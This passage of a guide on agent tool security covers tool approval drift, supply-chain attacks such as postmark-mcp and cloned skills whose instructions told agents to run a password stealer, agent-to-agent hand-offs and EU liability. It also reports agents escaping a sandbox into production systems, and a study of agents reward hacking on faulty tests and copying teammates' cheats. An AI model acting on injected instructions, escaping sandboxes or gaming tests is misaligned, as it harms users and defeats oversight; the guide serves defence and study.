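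With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending all messages through a central coordinator raised this share by about five percentage points compared with connecting agents directly. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the spread. Using more agents also reduced it, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Better design never removed the problem. The simulation used no language models and did not measure how many tasks would fail.

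Another approach drops the labels of data that the model did not use. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs contributed to each call. In a test with 34 attack calls, it removed much of the unnecessary labelling, and a policy based on the remaining labels still blocked all 34. But a wrong estimate could release private data, and 34 calls are too few to rule out rare mistakes. *Agent libOS* (2026) takes the safer position of never dropping a label just because the model appears not to have used the data.

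Kravchenko and colleagues keep the labels strict but give the agent approved ways to continue. They prove that reading more data never permits a send that the existing labels forbid. Someone must approve that call, or a trusted program must remove the sensitive details. The host can also prevent the problem by having a temporary copy of the agent read a risky document and return only an answer from a fixed list. A copy of the household assistant might read the letter and return "tax bill" or "advertisement". The main assistant would never see the letter's text, although a malicious letter could still make the copy choose the wrong answer.

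In the researchers' tests, agents with this system completed 64–91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The tests used policies that the researchers had prepared, and the corresponding author works for Archestra, a company in this market. A deployer would have to decide who may approve exceptions and which programs to trust to remove private details, and a careless choice could undo the protection.

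### When data reaches a remote server

The bank statement example assumed that the summariser runs on the family's computer. If it runs on somebody else's server, calling it already sends the statement out, and the host should refuse the call. A host that labels only the summary would check the data after the server's operator had received a full copy.

The household could add the operator to the statement's list of destinations. The host would then restrict the returned summary, but it could not see whether the operator stored the statement, used it for another purpose or passed it to a subcontractor. ChainCaps explicitly excludes compromised tool servers from its guarantee. The host can only limit what the operator receives, for example by removing account numbers before the call or by using a local summariser.

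## Keeping an approval valid when the tool changes

An approval covers a tool as it was when it was approved. Tools keep changing afterwards, and some changes reach an agent without anyone installing anything, so whoever approved the household's mail tool may never learn that it now works differently. For the approval to stay valid, someone has to notice each change and decide whether it matters.

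### Five ways an approval goes out of date

A hash detects some of these changes and misses others.

| Change | Does a hash detect it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher releases a new package version | Yes, if the host recorded the package's hash | Comparing the old and new code |
| The publisher changes a tool's description or parameters | Yes, if the host hashed the definition it received | Reading the new text |
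| The operator alters a remote server without a new version | Only if the tool's definition changes too | Repeating earlier test requests |
| Somebody rewrites a web page that a skill links to | Only if the host hashes the page whenever the agent reads it | Copying the page into the skill |
| The tool gets a new owner | No, because the files stay the same until the next release | A notice from the registry |

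The MCP Registry keeps versions of a server's own description, packages and addresses, but Kraishan points out that it keeps none of the tool definitions. Comparing two versions of a server's entry therefore cannot show what changed in its tools.

Even a tool with a pinned version can behave differently over time if it depends on an online service. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same requests to a set of tools for 77 days. The answers from an AWS recommendation tool drifted gradually, although its pinned version stayed the same. Their difference score rose from 0.10 after one day to the maximum of 1.00 after 55 days. Drift doesn't prove tampering, since a weather tool should give a new answer every day. Repeating requests is most useful for tools whose answers should stay the same, such as a receipt reader given the same receipt.

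### The postmark-mcp case

The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send mail through Postmark, an email delivery company. Its publisher had copied the company's code and name, but Postmark was not involved.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the package's first release to 15 September 2025. The publisher released 15 ordinary versions by 17 September. Version 1.0.16, released that day, added one line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. Koi's monitoring system flagged the new behaviour. Koi contacted the developer, who deleted the package without replying. It was gone from npm by 25 September. A day later, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed 1.0.16 as the first malicious version, in a format that scanners can read.

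Koi wrote that the package had become part of developers' daily work, but by Snyk's dates, developers had only about two days to come to trust the harmless versions. Koi also reported 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 in total. Koi acknowledged that its estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 leaked emails a day was a guess. The company assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use and that each of those belonged to a different organisation.

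A host that had pinned version 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless code. A host that compared only tool definitions would probably have missed the attack, because Snyk found no other notable difference between the code of 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. Checking the server's self-reported version number would not have helped either, because release 1.0.18 reported its version to hosts as 1.0.0.

Deleting the package from npm did not stop installed copies from forwarding mail. Users had to uninstall them, search their mail logs for the outside address and replace any passwords they had sent by email.

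### Cloned skills that later turned malicious

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described a similar attack on skills.sh, a public registry run by the web company Vercel. The attacker cloned the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a look-alike name. The clones were identical to the harmless originals when they appeared on the registry on 5 July, but on 11 July the attacker added setup instructions that told agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills by 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

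TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported 1.7 million downloads for this family of skills. The registry counts installs, not victims, so one person can be counted many times, and the total combines several skills that refer to one another. Six of the skills were on the trending list on 11 July, and individual skills later showed counts near 300,000. If most users installed all six, the 1.7 million downloads could represent fewer than 300,000 users. Installing a skill also did no harm unless the agent then ran the malicious code. Zenity Labs does not know how many people were affected.

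The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, and defenders spotted both within two hours. The malicious skills stayed up for 22 days. Waiting a day before installing a new version protects against many hijacked packages, but it would not have helped with these skills or with postmark-mcp.

In June 2026, the security company AIR reported that it had reached about 26,000 agents with a test skill by first getting the skill through review and then rewriting a web page it linked to. According to The Hacker News (2026), nobody has independently confirmed the figure.

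### Coding agents that did not check their pins

Pinning works only if the host confirms that it received the version it requested. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that four coding agents skipped this check for plugins. Somebody who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code while the agent still reported the approved version. A marketplace could not fully fix the flaw, because the missing check belonged in the agent.

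Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex version 0.146.0. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no fix for GitHub Copilot as of 27 September. Google will not fix Gemini CLI, which it is retiring. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as a single line that compares the fetched code with the pin and stops if they differ. AIR sells a competing marketplace and has a reason to stress the danger, but OpenAI's public changelog for Codex includes the same check.

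Some installations have no pin to verify. Red Hat (2026) warned that a user who reinstalls a Claude Code plugin can receive whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment.

### From approval to recall

The host, the deployer and the registry can share the work of keeping an approval valid:

1. Record the approved tool. The host stores the package's hash, each tool's name, description and parameters, the publisher, and any web pages the tool relies on. For a remote server, it also stores the answers to a few test requests.
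2. Compare at each connection. The host checks the tool against this record, and checks again if the server announces a new tool list during a session. Until somebody has dealt with a difference, the host keeps the old version or suspends the tool.
3. Decide which changes need a fresh review. Software can accept some changes, and a person examines the rest.
4. Roll out in stages. The deployer gives the new version to a few agents before the others.
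5. Revoke a bad version. The registry or the deployer withdraws the approval, and hosts refuse further calls.
6. Reach the copies already installed. Host makers disable them where they can, and the deployer tells users which data and passwords may have leaked.

Few hosts seem to ask for a new approval when a tool changes. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that did so when a tool began to accept more kinds of input, though they could not determine the behaviour of two. VS Code, for example, keeps an approval as long as the tool's identifier stays the same.

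Registries that inspect tools need a similar routine for their own findings. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the MCP Registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. Rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most often would catch about 20% of the previously listed servers whose descriptions changed. Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever its description's hash changes, and also sweeping the whole catalogue regularly. The rechecks triggered by hash changes are manageable because the registry had about 39 description changes a day, each to a text of at most 100 characters. These figures measure changes to the registry's summaries of servers, not to the tools themselves.

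### Which changes need a fresh review

If a host asks people to approve every change, they will soon do so without reading the requests. Asking only when an update breaks something, a common alternative, can miss a dangerous update that leaves every existing call working. For example, version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a tool server that runs commands on the user's computer, let the agent choose the command interpreter. A rule written for one interpreter might not block the same commands in another.

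Ameur and colleagues distinguish the two questions formally. Let [S] be the set of calls that a tool's old parameter schema accepts, and [S′] the set that the new one accepts. An update is compatible if every old call still works:

[S] ⊆ [S′]

Now let K be the parameters that affect security, such as an email's recipient, and let π_K[S] be the combinations of values that the old schema allows for them. The old approval can carry over if the update allows no new combination:

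π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

Suppose the household's mail tool can send only to the accountant and the family mailbox, and an update lets it send to any address. The update is compatible because both old recipients still work, but it fails the second test because the tool can now send to more recipients. By default, SchemaCaps treats every parameter as relevant to security, so a publisher cannot avoid the test by giving a dangerous parameter a harmless-sounding name.

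Ameur and colleagues applied four rules to 565 updates of public tool servers:

| Rule | When it asks for a new approval | Tools it asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the schema and description | Either one changes | 2,004 |
| Pin the schema | The schema changes | 1,197 |
| SchemaCaps | The new schema might allow something new | 645 |
| Compatibility | An old call might stop working | 617 |

SchemaCaps and the compatibility rule trigger approval requests for similar numbers of tools, but for different changes. The compatibility rule accepted 412 changes that let a tool take new input, at least 76 of which affected something security-related, such as where data goes. For third-party servers, pinning both schema and description triggered more than eight approval requests per update on average, compared with fewer than three for SchemaCaps.

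SchemaCaps accepts changes that affect only a tool's description, a common place for prompt injection. A host that uses it should scan new descriptions separately and show a reviewer what changed. None of the four rules detects new behaviour behind an identical schema, as in postmark-mcp. For a tool that sends data out, the host should also run the old and new versions in a sandbox with the same test message and compare what each version sends. That would have revealed the recipient added in postmark-mcp. In a test on 16 tasks with a server that turned malicious, the checks in *ProbeID* reduced corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

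### What car makers must show

Car makers have to answer the same question before they release a software update. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate for how it manages software updates. For each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects any approved system, such as the brakes, or adds functions that the vehicle did not have at approval. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority before release. Approved software can also carry an identification number that changes with the approval and that an inspector can read from the car.

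A tool registry could similarly require publishers to declare, with each release, any new parameters, web addresses or uses of data. Honest declarations would save reviewers a lot of work. But a tool's publisher may be anonymous and rarely knows which other tools an agent combines it with, whereas a car maker is a known company that has a lot to lose from a false declaration and knows which vehicles it built. So the host would still have to compare each release with its own record.

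### When a tool changes hands

A change of owner needs attention before the new owner releases anything. For example, The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension that saved memory by pausing unused tabs, had more than two million users. Its creator sold it in 2020. Chrome installed the new owner's updates automatically, and in February 2021 Google removed the extension for containing malware.

Chrome asks users to approve an extension again if an update needs permissions that trigger a new warning. It doesn't ask again if a new owner misuses permissions that users have already granted. Skills have the same weakness, and someone can take over a skill without buying it. AIR says it found 925 skills that outsiders had hijacked or could hijack by taking over the repositories behind them. A registry should therefore tell every host that lists a tool when the tool's owner changes, and hosts should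 hold updates until somebody has checked the new owner.

### Rolling out in stages

A deployer can release a new version of a tool to a small group of agents and watch what it does before releasing it to the rest. This limits the damage from a bad release, but two versions then run side by side, and the same call can have different effects in each.

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports such a difference in GitHub's tool server. If an agent asks for a new code repository without saying whether it should be private, version 1.3 makes it public and version 1.4 makes it private. An agent could prepare the call for version 1.4, expecting a private repository, but during a staged rollout or a return to the old version, the call could reach version 1.3 and make the code public. Deployers should keep each task on one version throughout and have agents state important settings explicitly.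 In the researchers' test, a call that asked for a private repository produced one in both versions.

Staging works for packages the deployer installs. The operator of a remote server can change it for all users at once, so the deployer would need the operator to offer the old and new versions separately.

### Revoking a tool and reaching its copies

Removing a tool from a registry stops new installations from there, but other copies can remain available. OpenSourceMalware found that when OpenClaw's team removed malicious skills from ClawHub's database, the skills stayed in the project's public GitHub copy, which many people were cloning. After the Paperclip attack, Zenity Labs warned that the malicious instructions might survive in other catalogues and on users' machines.

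Google could disable The Great Suspender in users' browsers because it controlled Chrome, and a host maker has similar control over its own application. The application can check a revocation list at startup and at short intervals afterwards, compare installed tools against it by hash, and refuse to run any that are listed. Matching by name alone could miss a renamed copy or block a harmless version. If the list is unavailable, the host could keep running tools that only read public information and suspend those that send data out.

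Revoking a tool's approval cannot recover data the tool has already sent out. The notice to users should give the first bad version and the dates it was available, so they can work out which messages and passwords to treat as stolen.

### How much exposure each delay adds

Suppose 3,000 agents use a tool every day and its publisher releases a malicious version. Somebody notices after six days, and hosts refresh their lists of approved tools within one more. If N is the number of agents, the exposure is at most:

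N × (days to notice + days to refresh) = 3,000 × (6 + 1) = 21,000 agent-days

The true figure would be lower if some agents received the new version late or some hosts refreshed early. These numbers are illustrative, but they allow a comparison of the possible improvements:

| Improvement | Calculation | Maximum agent-days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 × 7 | 21,000 |
| Hosts refresh every hour | 3,000 × (6 + 1/24) | 18,125 |
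| Somebody notices after two days | 3,000 × (2 + 1) | 9,000 |
| Only 150 agents get the new version in the first week | 150 × 7 | 1,050 |

The refresh delay is the easiest to shorten, because a host maker can usually do this by changing a setting. However, it accounts for only 3,000 of the 21,000 agent-days. The time to notice accounts for the other 18,000, and reducing it can require monitoring and staff. The exception is changes that a hash detects, which the host can find automatically at the next connection and respond to by suspending the tool before the agent uses it.

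Staging has the largest effect in this example, but that effect depends on the 150 agents revealing the problem as quickly as 3,000 would. If the deployer released the version to everyone after six days and somebody noticed the problem only on day ten, the exposure would be 150 × 6 + 3,000 × 5, or 15,900 agent-days.

### Security fixes that should not wait

The same precautions delay repairs. If the new version fixes a security flaw, holding it back from 2,850 agents for six days adds 17,100 agent-days of exposure to the flaw. If the version is malicious, the staged release prevents 19,950 agent-days of exposure to it.

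Fixes are probably much more common than malicious releases. If there were 50 fixes for every malicious release, the delay would be worthwhile only if a day with the malicious version did at least 43 times as much harm as a day with the flaw (50 × 17,100 / 19,950). That is possible, because a malicious version can attack every agent that runs it, while an attacker still has to find and exploit a flaw. Once attackers are exploiting the flaw, waiting is much harder to justify.

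A deployer can hold ordinary updates for the staged rollout but have a reviewer examine an urgent fix the same day and release it to all agents if the changes match the flaw it is supposed to repair. The reviewer should look for an independent report of the flaw rather than rely on the publisher's claim that the release is urgent, since an attacker could make the same claim. If the review takes longer, the deployer can switch off the affected tool in the meantime.

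Publishers do not always announce their fixes, though. According to Digital Matters, the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 left out its fix for plugin pinning. A deployer who fast-tracked only releases labelled as security fixes would have left that flaw open for longer.

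## Handing work to another company's agent

The host sees each call to a tool, even if the tool has changed since its approval. But when the household assistant passes its tax question to another company's agent, the host sees only the question and the answer. The tax agent plans its own steps, uses tools the household never chose and may pass part of the work to a third company. The household's host can't check that combination of tools or limit the individual calls to them.

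The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes it a principle that agents cooperate without revealing their plans, memory or tools to one another. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that more than 150 organisations support the protocol, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation that August.

### One hand-off, step by step

Suppose a tax advice firm runs the agent that receives the household's question.

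1. The assistant fetches the agent card from a fixed address on the firm's domain. The card names the firm, lists the agent's skills and connection addresses, and states how callers must log in.
2. If the card has a signature, the assistant checks it. Somebody on the household's side decides separately whether to trust the firm.
3. The assistant obtains a credential through a login system outside A2A and attaches it to its requests.
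4. The assistant sends the question and the tax letter. The tax agent answers at once or opens a task, which has an ID and a state such as "working" or "input required".
5. The tax agent does the work in its own way. It might ask a third agent to retrieve last year's tax return.
6. If the third agent needs permission that it lacks, it pauses its task. The tax agent can then pause its own task too, so that the request travels back to somebody in the household.
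7. The tax agent returns a document with the amount owed and marks the task "completed".

The tax agent itself decides whether the task is "completed", and A2A does not require it to disclose which tools or other agents contributed. The document can also contain a prompt injection, so the assistant should treat it like the output of any untrusted tool.

Requests are also hard to restrict. A company's gateway can refuse an MCP call by the name of the tool, but an A2A request has no field that names the skill the caller wants. The receiving agent has to infer it from the message, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). The household's host could not easily allow "calculate our tax" while blocking "file our return". AGNTCY, an open-source project for agent identity and discovery, proposes an extension that lets callers declare the intended operation. The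 declaration could only narrow what the caller may already do, so that a caller couldn't claim powers it didn't have. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

### What a signed agent card proves

Someone who altered the tax agent's card could redirect the family's letter to a server they control. To prevent this, the firm can put the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order, and sign it. According to the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, the signature still protects the card when a registry or cache stores it, while an encrypted connection protects it only during transfer.

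As with a signed package, the host still has to know whose key signed the card. A card's signature can include the address of the key that checks it, so an impostor could sign a false card and point to their own key. The check would succeed unless the host had decided beforehand which keys to accept. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that the operator needs a policy for which keys to accept and for revoked keys and cards. Signing is also optional, so if a host accepts unsigned cards, an attacker can remove the signature.

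A genuine card may still be wrong about the agent's skills, or contain instructions aimed at the model that reads it. The firm can also replace the model or tools behind the agent without changing the card. So a signature can help the host confirm that the card is unaltered and, if the host knows whose key it is, where the card came from, but not how the agent behaves.

### Credentials for one task

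The tax agent may need access to more of the family's papers. Giving it a family member's password would be quickest, but then the access log wouldn't show whether the person or the agent had opened a file. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns against this practice and recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the user or system that operates it. The post also warns against long-lived access keys.

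AGNTCY sketches a narrower credential. Adapted to the household, it would contain:

| Part of the credential | Example |
|---|---|
| User | The parent who asked the question |
| Agents | The tax agent, acting for the household assistant |
| Task | The ID of this tax question |
| Permitted action | Read |
| Resource | The folder of tax papers |
| Expiry | One hour after approval |
| Key | The tax agent must prove that it holds a particular private key |

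The server that stores the folder would check every part of the credential before releasing a file. The last part would prevent a thief who copied the credential from using it without the private key. *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft, applies the same idea by having agents sign every request.

Rights should also shrink whenever one agent delegates to another. If Rₙ is the set of rights at step n, the rule is:

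Rₙ₊₁ ⊆ Rₙ

In the household's case, the sets might be:

- Assistant: R₀ = {read tax letters, read last year's return, read bank statements, mail the accountant}
- Tax agent: R₁ = {read tax letters, read last year's return}
- Third agent: R₂ = {read last year's return}

If an attacker took over the third agent, last year's return would be at risk but the bank statements would not. The server or the issuer of the credentials has to enforce the rule, because a hijacked agent in the middle can't be relied on to do it. Neither the server nor the issuer can enforce the purpose of the task. A server can check a request against "read last year's return", but it can't check whether the request helps to "find out what we owe". It also can't control what the third agent does with the return after reading it.

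Most of this scheme is still a proposal. AGNTCY's identity service does not issue such credentials, though it can enforce standing rules about which tools an agent may call and which calls need a person's approval. A2A defines how an agent pauses to ask for authority, but does not specify what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. An agent may not assume that an approval extends to later messages in the same task. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare adds that any credential should reach the agent that needs it through a separate channel, because every agent along the chain could read a credential sent through A2A.

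AGNTCY argues for task-based limits by citing an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents broke out of their sandbox and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The example only partly supports the argument, because those agents exploited an unknown software flaw, and a narrow credential cannot stop an agent that bypasses the credential check.

### Finding and naming agents

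A2A has no standard registry, so the assistant needs another way to find the tax agent and establish who owns it. A company can use either of two approaches or combine them.

The first relies on web domains. A firm publishes its agent card at the fixed address, and its control of the domain links the card to the firm. Callers can identify themselves in a similar way. Normally, each agent has to register with each partner's login system, so a company with five agents and 20 partners would need 100 registrations. Under a draft standard called Client ID Metadata Documents, an agent instead uses a web address as its name and publishes its public keys there. The current MCP specification recommends this method when the agent has not already registered with the partner.

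AGNTCY's approach builds on the login systems that companies already use, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID. It derives an identifier from the agent's registration there and issues a signed "badge" that can contain the whole agent card. Organisations can search for agents in a federated directory that they share. A partner can therefore check more than a domain name, but still has to decide whether to trust the badge's issuer.

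Domains appear to be more widely used in practice. Ghumare says every tool tries the fixed address first. AGNTCY has released its badges and identifiers but gives no usage figures in its account of them. There is no good count for A2A either, because an organisation can support the protocol without sending work to another company's agent.

### NIST's work on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, November 2026).

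NIST has since published a summary of the comments, an online resource hub and two blog posts. The second post, by Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, appeared in October. NIST (2026) also finalised general guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. The agent project itself is at an earlier stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, still invited comments in mid-November and listed a draft project description as a future step. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page now uses in place of "AI".)

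A deployer therefore has advice from NIST but no agent identity standard to test a supplier against. The project may also leave out the hardest cases. It focuses on agents inside enterprises, and Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* reports that it excludes external agents from untrusted sources for now. That would probably exclude a tax agent that the household's assistant found online.

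### Agents that behave differently in groups

Identity checks and narrow credentials do not show how an agent will behave once it works with others. Recent experiments suggest that testing each agent alone can badly mislead deployers about this behavior.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work properly. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, usually with each submission marked "accepted" or "rejected".

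These are the main results for the model that Vaid used most, GPT-5.6 Luna, drawn from several experiments:

| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, but told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| After an accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
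| After an unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The presence of other agents explains only part of the rise in cheating from 7% to 94%. One sentence about how acceptance worked led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. In a separate experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, seeing one from another agent raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents after Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without warnings. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the difference from agents that had not seen one largely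 disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

Models varied a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. This doesn't show that one company's agents are generally safer, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, so the percentages may not apply to tax advice. But agents from different companies could also share a record of accepted work. A deployer should test an agent while it can see other agents' work, including bad work that somebody has approved.

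There is less evidence on agents from different makers working together. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt that combined Claude 3 Opus with Meta's Llama 2 70B, both now several generations old. The pair produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. Nugteren attributes the failure solely to the interaction between the models, but the experiment studied adversaries who deliberately combine models to get around their safeguards. It shows that separate safety tests can miss what a pair makes possible, but not how often two companies' agents would cause harm by accident.

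### What to record at each hand-off

Suppose the tax agent returns the wrong amount. The assistant may have sent the wrong letter, the tax agent may have misread it, or a calculator that the tax agent used may have had last year's rates. To tell these apart, each party should record five things whenever it passes on work or receives it:

| Record | Household example |
|---|---|
| Who acted | The tax agent's identifier, and a hash of its card |
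| Instructions received | The question and the tax letter |
| Tools and versions used | The tax calculator's version, and the third agent's identifier |
| Output | The amount owed and the document returned |
| Authority relied on | The credential, and the parent's approval with its time |

Records from different companies are useful together only if someone can match them. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how a request moves through software, sets standard names for common details such as the model used and the tool called. A2A's development kits include it as an optional extra, and Ghumare recommends labelling each recorded step with A2A's task and context IDs. The July revision of MCP also specifies how to pass a trace identifier from one system to the next. With these identifiers, an investigator could connect the assistant's request to the tax firm's calculation if the firm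 kept its records and agreed to share them.

Even with good records, tracing a failure to its source takes a lot of work. Nugteren reports a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI systems identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failure logs and marked 15–30% of the cases as uncertain. In a dispute between companies, each side would normally start with only its own part of the log.

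US agencies have started advising organisations on keeping evidence. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices, including collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say deployers may also use them.

### Records that outsiders can check

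An ordinary log is only as trustworthy as the company that keeps it. If the tax firm signs its records, it can't later deny issuing them, but they could still be false. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes a stronger method, in which software called cMCP runs in a protected area inside a processor. It checks each tool call against a written policy and produces a signed record of the decision. The processor also signs a statement of which code and policy it loaded, so an outsider can check that nobody swapped them.

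The method has important gaps. cMCP is a developer preview, and its records cover which tools an agent called and the policy decisions, but not what happened inside the tool server. By default it signs one record per session instead of one per call. Researchers have also used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the signing keys from fully updated processors. They needed physical access to the machine, which a tax firm running its own servers would have.

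### Privacy and trade secrets

Sharing a complete record would reveal the family's tax details and the tools and suppliers the tax firm uses. The firm may regard its tools and suppliers as a trade secret, and A2A lets it keep them private. Agent cards can also reveal too much. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft that was due to expire in September, warns that cards expose all of an agent's capabilities and that presenting the same card everywhere makes the agent easy to track. It proposes a card format that lets an agent disclose only some of its details at a time.

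A similar compromise could work for records. The tax firm would keep the full record, combine it with a long random number, and send the household a signed hash of the two along with the answer. The hash would reveal nothing useful, and the random number would prevent anyone from working out a short record by trying likely amounts. In a dispute, the firm could show the record and the number to an investigator, who would recompute the hash to detect any later change. The firm could still leave something out of the original record or refuse to show it.

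The parties therefore need to agree before the hand-off on who may see the full record and how long each side must keep it. Nugteren suggests basing the level of detail and the retention period on the risk. For a question about a filing deadline, it might be enough to keep the identifiers and the answer for a few weeks. If the agent files a return, both sides should keep the full record for at least as long as the tax authority can challenge the return.

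## Settling who is liable for harm

Records from each hand-off can help show which tool or agent caused a loss. Who is legally liable depends on the kind of loss as well as on who made the mistake.

The household's assistant might search for an archive tool and connect to one from a small software company, and a bug in the tool might then overwrite years of scanned family records with blank pages. Or an instruction hidden in a letter might make the assistant mail the family's bank statements to a stranger. In both cases, the family bought the assistant from a firm that sells it under its own name, using another company's host and a third company's model.

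### The EU's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, requires EU countries to hold manufacturers liable for harm from defective software even if nobody was careless. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December. The original text had 9 December, which left products released that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, and a correction in May 2026 fixed the date. An assistant released earlier stays under the old rules unless an update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

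Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system is a manufacturer, and so is a company that puts its own name on somebody else's product, such as the firm that sold the family its assistant. Only people can claim, not companies, and only certain losses count:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
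| Damaged property | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the data are used for work |
| Leaked data | Not by itself |
| Lost money with none of the covered damage | No |

A wrong answer from the tax agent would fall in the last row, even if it led to a large penalty. The family would need a claim under its contract or national law.

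### If the family's records are destroyed

The family can claim the cost of recovering or restoring its records, such as the fee for a data recovery service or for duplicate bank statements. If it can restore everything from a free backup, it may have no financial loss to claim. Compensation for distress at losing irreplaceable papers depends on national law.

The exclusion for work could matter a great deal in a folder of tax papers, because if one parent is self-employed, some of the receipts are probably business records. The European Parliament and Council say in the directive's recitals, its introductory notes, that even partly professional use rules out a claim for data. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, written evidence to the German parliament, law professor Wendehorst (2026) argues that the directive's wording leaves open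 whether trivial professional use is enough to rule out a claim. She recommends looking at the main use instead.

To win, the family must prove that a product was defective, that it suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A folder of blank pages doesn't show which company's software failed, but several rules help:

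- If the claim is plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that its product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. An archive tool that erases what it files would probably qualify.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely. It does not have to explain how the AI system works.

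The company can try to rebut each presumption. If more than one company is liable, the family can claim the full amount from any of them. No contract can limit or exclude liability to the family, but contracts can determine who bears the cost afterwards.

| Party | What the family must show | Main defence | What a contract can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The archive tool was defective | It supplied free open-source software outside any business | Protect a small publisher from claims by the host maker |
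| Host maker | The assistant was defective, or a defective tool was within the maker's control | Somebody else connected the tool without its consent | Let it recover money from the publisher |
| Model developer | A defective model made the assistant defective | The defect came from the host's design | Cap what the host maker can recover |
| Deployer | It sold the defective assistant under its own name | It never presented itself as the maker | Let it recover money from the host maker |
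| Registry operator | It supplied the tool commercially and did not identify a responsible company | It only listed the tool, or identified a company in time | Require publishers to give a legal name and address |

A court can reduce the compensation of a user who brings a claim if the user was at fault. A host maker might point out that a parent clicked "approve" before the tool changed the files. The recitals make that argument harder, because foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. Few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command, so a host maker would struggle to argue that careless approval was unforeseeable.

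Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software they still control, including from an update or the lack of a security update. If the archive tool had worked until its publisher released a faulty new version, the publisher would still be liable.

### Does tool discovery count as consent?

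The host maker is liable for the archive tool's bug only if the tool was connected to the assistant within the maker's control, meaning that the maker connected it or authorised or consented to someone else doing so. The directive does not seem to have been written with agents that choose their own tools in mind, and there are good arguments on both sides about whether a tool chosen this way falls within the maker's control.

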